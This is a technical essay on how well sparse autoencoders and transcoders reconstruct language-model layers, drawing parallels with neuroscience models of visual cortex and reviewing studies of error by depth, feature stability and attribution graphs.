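Here $\text{He}_n$ is the $n$th Hermite polynomial, for example $\text{He}_2(t)=t^2-1$ and $\text{He}_4(t)=t^4-6t^2+3$. *Linear Regression with Self-Selection Bias in Polynomial Time* (2026) proves a more general version of this identity. The variance of $\text{He}_n(t)$ is $n!$, a standard result that *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023) lists, so the model captures a variance of $n!\prod_i w_i^2$. The squared weights add up to 1, and their product is largest when they are all equal to $1/n$. No one-filter model can therefore explain more than

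$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{n!}{n^n}$$

of the variance, whatever its output curve. For large $n$, each additional input divides this limit by about 2.7.

### Adding filters

A single hidden layer with enough filters can reproduce the product exactly. Carlini, Catalisano and Geramita (2011), in *The Solution to Waring's Problem for Monomials*, proved that $x_1\cdots x_n$ is a sum of $2^{n-1}$ $n$th powers of weighted sums, and of no fewer. For three inputs, the four terms are

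$$x_1x_2x_3 = \tfrac{1}{24}\big[(x_1+x_2+x_3)^3 - (x_1+x_2-x_3)^3 - (x_1-x_2+x_3)^3 + (x_1-x_2-x_3)^3\big]$$

Giving each filter its own smooth curve doesn't reduce the number of filters needed. If the curves add up to the product, their terms of degree $n$ also add up to it, and those terms are $n$th powers of the same weighted sums.

The tree needs far fewer filters. Each pairwise product takes two, one for $s$ and one for $d$, and there are $n-1$ products.

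| Inputs | Stages in the tree | Most that one filter can explain | Filters in one exact layer | Filters in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 9.4% | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.24% | 128 | 14 |

A model that takes the preceding stage's outputs instead of the original inputs needs only two filters for any product in the tree, including the last one.

Artificial networks usually apply the same nonlinear curve in every unit. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The Power of Deeper Networks for Expressing Natural Functions*, showed that for a broad class of smooth curves, a network with one hidden layer then needs $2^n$ units to multiply $n$ numbers, even if an arbitrarily close approximation is enough. ReLU is outside this class. It is made of straight pieces, so a ReLU layer needs more units as the permitted error shrinks. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*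 (2016) gives the example of multiplying 32 numbers, which takes 160 units in a deep network and more than four billion in a single hidden layer.

Most of the reduction in units comes from adding a second hidden layer. Multiplying 16 inputs with one hidden layer needs 65,536 units. Rolnick and Tegmark's two-layer construction uses 64 units to multiply the inputs in four groups of four and 16 more to multiply the four results, for a total of 80. Four layers reduce the total only to 60.

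### Which real computations this resembles

Language models do multiply signals. For example, attention multiplies the information from an earlier position by a weight that depends on the text. But a product of normally distributed variables is an unusually hard case for a shallow model.

If each of the $n$ inputs is 0 or 1, their product is 1 only when all of them are 1. A single filter with weights of 1 and a threshold just below $n$ reproduces this exactly for any $n$. A feature that responds only when several on-off features are all present can therefore be easy to model, even if the network computes it in many stages. Stages that only add signals don't reduce a shallow model's accuracy either, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

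The product is also uncorrelated with any single input and with the product of any smaller group, so a shallow model has no simpler pattern to start from. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found a different pattern in trained networks. They hid parts of an input and split the effect on the output into contributions from single parts, pairs and larger groups. In a classifier of film reviews and a model that matches images with captions, the strongest contributions were few and involved small groups. On average, removing one member from a strongly interacting group left another group on the list of strongest contributions more than 80% of the time. Both networks are small by current standards, and the experiments measured effects on the final output instead of an inner layer.

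A small change to the example produces this kind of pattern. If the inputs have a mean of 1 instead of 0, the output is $(1+x_1)\cdots(1+x_n)$, which contains a term for every group of inputs. One filter with equal weights explains 83% of the variance for two inputs, 67% for four and 44% for eight. The score still falls with each stage, but much more slowly. The formula $n!/n^n$ is therefore a worst case that shows why skipping stages causes error, but it can't be used to estimate the error in a real network.

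### Causes that largely disappear in a language model

Skipped stages are only one reason for the low neural scores, and several of the others barely apply to language models. A language model's activity has no noise to correct for, and researchers can collect as much of it as their budget allows, although even a large sample contains few examples of rare features.

Physiologists seldom know every input to the neuron they are recording. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested the effect of a missing input in a simulated zebrafish larva whose circuit they knew completely. They used the circuit's true equations but withheld the signal from the eyes. Without that signal the modelled activity died away, so the model predicted activity worse than a baseline that assumed no change. A model with the correct equations can therefore score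 very badly if it lacks an input. A per-layer transcoder doesn't have this problem because it receives the MLP's entire input.

Researchers can also avoid recording bias in a network, because they can use every unit instead of the few that an electrode happens to find. In tests by Han and colleagues that used known networks in place of the brain, the correct design was easier to identify when the comparison included all the units in a layer instead of a sample of 3,000. Researchers can still introduce bias when they choose which features to describe.

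### Causes that remain

Language models apply nonlinear stages in sequence, so a surrogate that skips stages has the same difficulty as an LN model of V4.

Context also matters in transformers, as it does in V1 through surround effects and normalization. Attention changes a token's vector according to the preceding text. Most transformers also rescale the vector by its overall size before each MLP, so the effect of one feature depends on the strength of the others.

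The third remaining cause is the choice of test data. Han and colleagues found that realistic images distinguished the correct network design from its rivals better than textures and noise did, even though the networks were the same. A surrogate's score likewise depends on both the surrogate and the text used to test it.

### What else differs between brains and language models

Researchers can read and change any number inside a language model, then rerun it with everything else the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the main methods: removing a component, replacing its activity with activity from another input, and shifting the activity in a chosen direction. Each tests whether a proposed part has the effect researchers attribute to it. Physiologists can also stimulate or silence neurons, but rarely as precisely, and they can't restore the brain to exactly the same state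 for a second trial.

The residual stream also carries the outputs of early layers directly to late ones, which can inflate a surrogate's score. Suppose 20 layers each add an independent vector of equal variance to the stream. The first ten account for half the variance after layer 20, so a surrogate that copies the stream at layer 10 scores 50% without modelling any of the later layers. The same copy predicts little of what layer 20's MLP adds. The MLP's output is therefore a harder and more informative target than the whole stream for surrogates that span several layers.

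Language models also have a readable output. A fixed matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token, so researchers can often describe a direction in a late layer by the tokens it makes more or less likely. The ventral stream has no comparable output just beyond inferotemporal cortex. A language model's middle layers are the furthest from anything a person can read directly, because early layers are close to the input tokens and late layers are close to the output tokens. Features may therefore be hardest to describe in the middle layers, even if surrogates are equally accurate at every depth.

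These similarities and differences lead to five predictions.

### Prediction 1: error grows with span, not with layer number

In the product tree, a model that takes the preceding stage's outputs as input is exact at every level with only two filters, but a model that takes the original inputs needs 2 filters at the first level, 8 at the second and 128 at the third. Per-layer transcoders with the same dictionary size and L0 should therefore show no general rise in error from early layers to late ones. Surrogates that skip stages should do worse the more stages they skip.

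Individual layers may still differ, because some MLPs may perform harder computations than others. Cells in the thalamic reticular nucleus and many simple cells in V1 receive input from the same relay cells, so they are the same number of synapses from the eye, yet LN models describe the simple cells much better. A fair test therefore keeps the predicted layer fixed and varies which layer supplies the surrogate's input.

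The prediction would be wrong if the error stayed level as that starting layer moved further back. It would also count against the prediction if the error of equally large per-layer transcoders rose steadily with depth in several language models.

### Prediction 2: scores fall on unfamiliar inputs

A surrogate can reduce error on its training text without getting the whole computation right. For example, the one-filter model of a product of four inputs explains 67% of the variance when the inputs have a mean of 1, but only 9.4% when the mean changes to 0. Refitting the model doesn't help, because the best curve is the same in both cases. When the mean is 1, most of the variance comes from simpler terms that the model handles well.

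A model can also learn shortcuts that work only on its training data. Lueckmann and colleagues used a language model to guide an automated search for models of the simulated zebrafish circuit. They trained the candidates on three patterns of visual motion and held back a fourth. The best candidate was almost perfect on new recordings of the three familiar patterns but much less accurate on the fourth.

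For a language model, the equivalent test would be to train a surrogate on ordinary web text and score it on material missing from the training set, such as computer code or an unfamiliar language. Training a second surrogate on the new material would show how much of any drop in score came from unfamiliarity and how much from the material being harder to model. Equal scores across many kinds of unfamiliar text would count against the prediction.

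### Prediction 3: the remainder has structure and shrinks slowly

In a noiseless network, the input determines whatever a surrogate misses. This error should therefore be partly predictable, and it should shrink slowly as the dictionary grows. For example, eight filters can reproduce the product of four inputs exactly, but the best two of those eight explain 20% of the variance, the best four 43% and the best six 69%.

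Rare features would have a similar effect. Suppose a layer has a million features, and each contributes variance in proportion to how often it occurs, with the second most common occurring half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. A dictionary of the 1,000 most common features would capture 52% of the variance. Doubling the dictionary to 2,000 features would raise this only to 57%.

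A larger dictionary may not help if a layer encodes some information nonlinearly. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studied networks trained to classify inputs whose correct labels depend on hidden variables. The best network represents the relevant variables linearly if it has at least as many dimensions as the labels require, but is generally nonlinear if it has fewer. In simulations that required eight dimensions, nonlinear encoders outperformed linear ones when they had fewer than eight, and both were nearly perfect with eight or more. A language model's final step is also a classification, over possible next tokens, but nobody knows how many dimensions that task requires.

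The prediction would be wrong if the error dropped quickly to near zero as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, or if other models given the layer's full input could predict none of the remaining error.

### Prediction 4: readable examples overstate coverage

Physiologists who searched for responsive neurons collected samples that made V1 look better understood than it was. Interpretability researchers can introduce the same bias when they publish the features that are easiest to describe, or the prompts on which an explanation works.

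*From Approximation to Emergence* treats legibility and coverage as separate requirements for an explanation. If a surrogate captures 80% of a layer's variance, and features that people can describe account for half of that, the described features cover 40% of the layer's variance, however convincing each description is. To measure coverage, researchers would sample features and prompts at random, weight each feature by its contribution, and count the surrogate's error as unexplained.

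If randomly chosen features and prompts gave results as good as the published examples, there would be no overstatement. Critics can also overstate how much is unexplained. Olshausen and Field counted every untested neuron as unexplained, but an untested feature in a language model may turn out to be readable.

### Prediction 5: good prediction does not establish faithfulness

The product example includes two models that compute the output differently but agree on every possible input, so no test of their final outputs on ordinary inputs would reveal the difference. With four inputs, the tree first computes $p = x_1x_2$ and $q = x_3x_4$, then multiplies them. In the single layer with eight filters, no unit or weighted sum of units equals $p$. An experimenter can set $p$ to zero in the tree and watch the output go to zero, but the single layer has no corresponding part to change.

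Lueckmann and colleagues saw the same problem in their zebrafish models. The most accurate unrestricted model largely missed the connections from one population of cells to the next and instead had connections within the second population that don't exist in the circuit.

High scores also don't distinguish between broader types of design. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 vision transformers as models of a known network. For many layers, neither type scored significantly better. In another comparison, the network AlexNet predicted brain recordings about as well as it predicted a second copy of AlexNet trained from a different random start.

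Knowing something about the wiring can help. In *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits*, Bagherian, Gornet and colleagues (2021) tried to recover the connections of simulated retinal circuits from their inputs and outputs. They succeeded only when they knew which connections were excitatory and which inhibitory. Lueckmann and colleagues repeated their search with a diagram that showed which connections existed but not how strong they were. The error in the recovered connections fell more than 30-fold, and the new model handled the unfamiliar motion much better.

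Researchers with access to a language model's weights have its complete wiring. Per-layer transcoders follow that wiring between layers, although they may misrepresent the steps inside each MLP. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can skip layers, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that it follows the original steps. This prediction would be wrong if the surrogates with the best prediction scores also reliably matched the original model's responses to interventions, whatever their design and however many layers they span. The score alone would then be a good guide to faithfulness.

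## Sparse autoencoders measured layer by layer

An SAE reconstructs the same activations it receives, so its span is zero at every layer. The error of SAEs still varies a good deal with depth, so skipped stages can't be the only source of error. Researchers have measured this error at every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion parameters. The error doesn't rise steadily from the early layers to the late ones.

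### Error and dictionary size

A larger dictionary lowers the error, but with diminishing returns. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a formula to SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network:

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

Here $n$ is the number of features in the dictionary and $k$ is the number active at once. $L$ is the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, at a rate set by $\alpha(k)$. The floor $B(k)$ is the error that the formula predicts would remain however large the dictionary became.

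In the GPT-4 fit, $\alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k$ and $B(k) = e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}$. With $k = 50$ active features, $\alpha$ is 0.181 and the floor $B$ is 0.19. Increasing the dictionary from 131,000 to 16 million features then lowers the first term from 0.20 to 0.08 and the total error from 0.39 to 0.27. Halving the first term takes about 46 times as many features. Allowing more active features lowers the floor slightly and makes the first term fall faster as the dictionary grows.

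The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million features. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. A more common measure compares how much the reconstructions worsen predictions with how much setting the activations to zero does, and the same SAE scored 98.2% on it. This score looks much better only because zeroing the activations ruins the model's predictions.

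The fitted floor is extrapolated from dictionaries of limited size, and is better read as error that shrinks too slowly to notice over the sizes researchers can train. It can't be an absolute limit because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation its own feature and reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything.

### The depth profile in Gemma 2

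Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, studied how this formula changes from layer to layer. They measured all 844 residual-stream SAEs in Gemma Scope, a collection Google released in 2024. These SAEs cover every layer of both Gemma 2 models, 26 in the smaller and 42 in the larger.

Error rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle, dipped, and then climbed sharply at the last layers. This pattern was nearly the same on two collections of text. Allowing more active features lowered the error at every layer without changing the pattern.

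The benefit of a wider dictionary also depends on the layer. In Gemma, the exponent $\alpha$ is high near the input, low in the middle, and higher again about five-sixths of the way through, before dropping at the end. GPT-4's published formula comes from the same relative depth, so if GPT-4 resembles Gemma, the formula describes a layer where widening the dictionary helps more than it does at most others.

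Zaher and colleagues looked at the shape of the activations to explain the variation. A layer's activations lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move along it, and its curvature is how sharply it bends.

Reconstructing a curved set of points can take more features than reconstructing a straight one with the same intrinsic dimension. One feature can reconstruct every point on a straight ray from the origin. A circle centered on the origin also has an intrinsic dimension of one, but with eight evenly spaced features and one active at a time, the best reconstruction has an average error of 5% of the squared length. With sixteen features, the average error is still 1.3%.

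Surfaces with higher intrinsic dimension take far more features to cover. Covering a $d$-dimensional surface with points a distance $\delta$ apart takes on the order of $\delta^{-d}$ points, so if only one of an SAE's $n$ features is active at a time, the squared error falls roughly as $n^{-2/d}$. With $d = 20$, halving the squared error takes about 1,000 times as many features. An SAE with 50 active features can do better than this, but the number of features it needs also grows quickly with dimension. At six of Gemma's layers, the estimated dimension was between about 15 and 26.

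Zaher and colleagues tested whether these two properties predict $\alpha$ better than depth does. They held out a quarter of the layers at a time, as one continuous block, and left the layers next to it out of the fit as well. The table gives the fraction of the variation in $\alpha$ that each predictor explained. A negative value means the predictor did worse than guessing the average.

| Predictor | 2B, fitted layers | 2B, held-out layers | 9B, fitted layers | 9B, held-out layers |
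|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, flexible spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A formula based on curvature alone and fitted to the 2B model explained 92% of the variation in the 9B model.

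The comparison somewhat favours geometry, because the researchers measured geometry at the held-out layers, whereas a curve based on depth has to extrapolate to them. After they removed the smooth trend with depth, geometry could not predict what was left. The Gemma results therefore can't rule out some other property that changes along with geometry.

A synthetic experiment gives better evidence of cause because it varied intrinsic dimension and curvature independently. Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space and trained SAEs of five widths on each. Among the curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly reconstruction error fell as the SAEs got wider, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error that remained at the largest width, curvature explained 51% and intrinsic dimension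 23%. SAEs reconstructed the 13 flat surfaces almost perfectly.

Curvature was the best single predictor of $\alpha$ in Gemma, even though it seems to affect mostly the floor, probably because the fits left the floor out. Most layers in Gemma Scope have only two dictionary widths, too few to fit a floor, so the researchers set $B$ to zero. If the true floor is above zero, this makes the curve look flatter and lowers the measured $\alpha$. At three layers of the 2B model with more widths, $\alpha$ fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature increased when the fit left out the floor, but stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 when the fit included it.

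These results come from one family of models. The researchers could fit floors at only six layers. At those layers, higher floors went with higher curvature and dimension. Google trained the largest dictionaries, which have a million features, on about a quarter of the text they probably needed, so large dictionaries may look less useful than they are. The measurements cover only the residual stream, so they don't show how transcoder error varies by layer.

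### Late-layer features and the last layers

Features near the end of a model tend to be about the next token. Gao and colleagues avoided GPT-4's last layers because they wanted features not specialised for next-token prediction. Even three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small, they found features with clear effects on the output. One was active inside quotation marks and made closing marks more likely. Another helped copy capitalised phrases from earlier in the text.

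Their measurements across GPT-2 small are consistent with this. Short patterns of input tokens explained early-layer features better than late-layer ones, while removing a late-layer feature changed the scores of fewer possible next tokens than removing an early-layer one. A late feature may therefore be easier to describe by the tokens it promotes than by the tokens that activate it.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the activations of all layers to study how features change with depth. Since each layer adds to the existing residual stream, they expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over many texts, a typical feature was active at several layers, but on any one token it was often active at only one, and that layer varied from token to token. Features stayed active across more layers in larger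 models, whose adjacent layers are also more alike.

Nobody has established why the last layers of Gemma 2 are hard to reconstruct. Intrinsic dimension falls towards the end of the model, so it can't be the reason. Curvature stays high, but it levels off before the error climbs. One possibility is that a small number of features describes the final vector poorly because that vector has to set the scores of about 256,000 possible tokens at once.

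In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that error increased with depth but dropped at the final layer. They scaled the activations differently from Zaher and colleagues, which may explain some of the disagreement. Although the final layer had lower error, replacing its activations with reconstructions harmed GPT-2's predictions more than doing so at earlier layers with higher error. Few or no later layers remain to compensate for a mistake made so close to the output.

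### The structure of what is missing

In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues studied SAE error, the part of the activations that SAEs leave out, and called it dark matter. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. In Gemma 2's middle layers, the part of the error that no linear function predicted stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew tenfold.

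These findings agree with the prediction that the remainder has structure and shrinks slowly. The remainder also affects the model's predictions. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing a layer's activations with SAE reconstructions could harm those predictions several times more than random errors of the same size, and that the harm varied between layers.

Noise could explain the floor. Gao and colleagues suggested that part of the activations may have no structure for a dictionary to learn. Zaher and colleagues recount that SAEs trained on pure random noise improved very slowly with width, with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations. But SAEs also left errors on the curved synthetic surfaces, which contained no noise, so this kind of remaining error can occur without noise.

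Researchers have also found curved features in real models. The days of the week, for example, lie around a circle. Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic later found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve. Each sparse feature is active over a range of counts and covers one piece of the curve. The features can be interpreted individually, but a list of them doesn't make it obvious that they represent one continuous quantity.

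### One-step encoders and full sparse inference

An SAE may miss some of the structure in a layer's activations because of how it computes its features, rather than because of its dictionary. Sparse coding finds its coefficients through repeated competition between dictionary elements, while an SAE computes each feature in one step as $\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+c_i)$. This is a linear-nonlinear (LN) model of the layer's activations, with the same limits as an LN model of a neuron.

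Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features, $\mathbf{f}_1=(1,0)$, $\mathbf{f}_2=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $\mathbf{f}_3=(0,1)$, and that one of them is active at a time with any positive strength. The second feature's unit should respond only to $\mathbf{f}_2$. To avoid responding to $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_3$ however strong they are, its filter must have no positive weight on either dimension. But with such a filter, the unit can't respond to $\mathbf{f}_2$ without also responding to weak versions of $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_3$.

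An encoder with one more step can solve the problem:

$$a_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad a_3=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1), \qquad a_2=\sqrt2\,(x_1-a_1)$$

The second coefficient subtracts what the first has already accounted for, which is called explaining away. Some SAEs get part of this benefit from TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest features and sets the rest to zero. With $k=1$, TopK picks the right feature in the example because it compares the features with one another.

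In 2024 Charles O'Neill, Alim Gumran and David Klindt proved that a one-step encoder can't always recover the correct sparse code, even when a better method could. In their experiments, more expressive encoders recovered the codes more accurately for little extra computation, and gave more interpretable features in language models. But better methods of finding the code still leave most of an SAE's reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with a step-by-step search for the best features. This reduced the nonlinear part of the error only very slightly. Using the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more.

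### Comparisons with random baselines

Researchers often justify an SAE by showing that its features are interpretable. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied SAEs to untrained transformers with random weights. Across layers and model sizes, the features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from trained transformers. A random network preserves many of the patterns in text, so an interpretable feature need not be something the network learned to compute.

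Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The data had 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%, almost all of them the most common ones. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, but another type, BatchTopK, recovered only three of the 3,200 while still explaining about 67% of the variance.

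The artificial data had more active features per dimension than a real layer, with one for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 14 at a typical setting of the Gemma SAEs in the same study. Still, the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well using mostly the wrong features. Physiologists met the same problem when models with the wrong internal structure accurately predicted neurons' responses.

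Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with restricted versions. In one version they fixed the decoder directions, the $W_{\text{dec}}$ columns, at random values. In another they fixed the encoder filters. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder |
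|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept in one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The small gaps are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, so training can change it considerably. The fully frozen versions explained only about 60% of the variance. They also did worse at changing facts, with scores of about 0.6, and only 30% of the features in the frozen-encoder version were highly interpretable. However, the version with a frozen decoder matched the ordinary SAE at finding a known concept, probably because some of its 73,728 features match any given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests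 rather than a verdict on SAEs.

The tests are noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE several times with different random seeds. On the single-feature concept test, two scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap of 0.03 in the table. The threshold for automated interpretability was 0.016, so the table's gap on that test is probably real. Two other widely used tests gave some SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. Of 34 scores Chanin examined, only seven could distinguish four similar SAEs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Most of this work used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, so it shows little about how reliable the tests are at other depths.

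### Features that change from one run to the next

If an SAE finds the features a model uses, training it again from a different random start should give the same features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. More encouragingly, a 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues found that although the unstable features changed individually, as a group they covered much the same part of the activation space. It also found that the stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction and prediction performance.

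More training data helps an SAE's features settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the features have settled.

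Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important features in several models were unstable across training runs. They ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

They traced this to massive activations, very large values that early MLPs write at a few token positions. These values can make almost all of a layer's variance lie along one direction, which an SAE can reconstruct in many ways. To produce the vector $(1, 0)$, for example, it can use one feature pointing along $(1, 0)$, or two features, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, each with an activity of 0.625, so that their second components cancel. Removing either feature breaks the cancellation and introduces an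 error, so both features look important even though another run may not contain them.

TopK does not penalise the size of the activities, so it does not favour either solution. A penalty on their sum favours the single feature, because its total is 1 instead of 1.25. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty in experiments on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction. In models of V1, penalties close to a count of active units matched receptive fields better than a penalty on total activity. The best sparsity rule evidently depends on whether the aim is to match known receptive fields or to get the same features every time.

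Massive activations also inflate reconstruction scores. If a fraction $w$ of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

$$\text{error on the rest} \approx \frac{\text{total error}}{1-w}$$

In GPT-2, the dominant direction accounts for 97% of the variance ($w = 0.97$). The SAE explained 99.6% of the total variance, and the 0.4% it missed was about 13% of the variance outside that direction. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

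The effect depends strongly on the layer. In Pythia 1.4B, a small research model with 24 layers, one direction accounted for 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12, counting from zero, and only 14% and 8% of the top 50 features, respectively, recurred between runs. At the last layer, the dominant direction accounted for 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top features recurred. The most important features were therefore most reproducible at the end of the model, where we would expect them to be least reproducible if SAEs simply became less reliable with depth.

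A dominant direction could also distort a depth profile by making the middle layers look easier to reconstruct than the last. This effect probably does not explain the final rise in Gemma 2, because the error outside the dominant direction was typically only 2–5% larger than the total error in the released Gemma Scope SAEs.

Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top features then recurred across runs, and error on the rest of the activations fell by up to 34%. In a test that used top-ranked features to change whether a model preferred "is" or "are", the success rate in Pythia 1.4B rose from zero to 37.5%. But between a third and just over half of all the features in the dictionary still had no match in another run, so massive activations explain only part of the instability.

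### How laboratories use SAEs now

In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, especially on unfamiliar data. The team lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs. But later that year Google released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models.

Other laboratories have kept using SAEs as practical tools. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used them to study why training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it misbehave more widely, and traced part of the effect to features for a toxic persona. In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen Scope and presented its features as tools for developing language models. Finding a feature that is useful for tasks like these is easier than accounting for everything a layer represents, so SAEs can help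 with them even when much of the layer remains unexplained.

Researchers still need to score the newer collections carefully. Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the total error in Gemma Scope 2 and almost 99 times in Qwen Scope. The Qwen team had removed extreme activations before training. When Delisle and Tan excluded the most extreme 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers they tested, the ratio fell to about 1.03.

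## Cross-layer transcoders and skipped intermediate steps

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can predict a late MLP's output partly from features it read many layers earlier, much as a linear-nonlinear model predicts V4 responses straight from the image. A CLT that skips an intermediate step may predict the output badly, or may predict it well without showing how the network computed it.

### Training a CLT

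Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers of a CLT together by minimising the sum of two losses. The first is the reconstruction error, added up over the layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}-\mathbf{y}^{\ell}\big|^2$$

The second is a sparsity penalty:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,|\mathbf{w}_i^{\ell}|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

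Here $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activity of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$. Each feature has a decoder vector for every layer it writes to, and $\mathbf{w}_i^{\ell}$ is these vectors joined end to end. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $c$ sets how soon it levels off. Since $\tanh$ never exceeds 1, the penalty on strongly active features is close to a count of them.

Neither loss rewards the CLT for taking the same steps as the original network. But the CLT has to match every MLP's output, not only the final prediction, which rules out some alternatives.

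The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features had an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%. These errors are averages over all layers, so they don't show whether the deep layers were harder to fit.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

During training, the CLT receives only the original model's activations. In the replacement model, it replaces every MLP and receives activations that already contain reconstruction errors from earlier layers, so errors can build up from layer to layer.

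The 50% match in top tokens comes from this test, for which Ameisen and colleagues chose fairly hard prompts. They kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for transcoders in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts for an AI agent's memory tasks. The difference in prompts alone could account for much of the gap.

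In the corrected version for a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and the numbers by which normalization divides each vector. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms, which add back whatever the CLT missed. They draw these contributions as an attribution graph that ends at the predicted token. An error term can influence later features but has no inputs, so the graph can't be used to trace a cause back past it.

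Two measures of these graphs are relevant to skipped steps. Average path length is the average number of links between the prompt's tokens and the output, with more weight on stronger paths. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. A third measure, completeness, gives partial credit by taking the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error terms and averaging it with more weight on important nodes. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the measures with graphs for two prompts, using 10 million features in both the CLT and the per-layer transcoders.

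| Measure | Prompt | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | an analogy about capital cities | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | a sentence about patent examiners | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness | a sentence about patent examiners | 0.80 | 0.78 |

On a larger set of prompts, too, switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT improved these scores more than any other change they tried.

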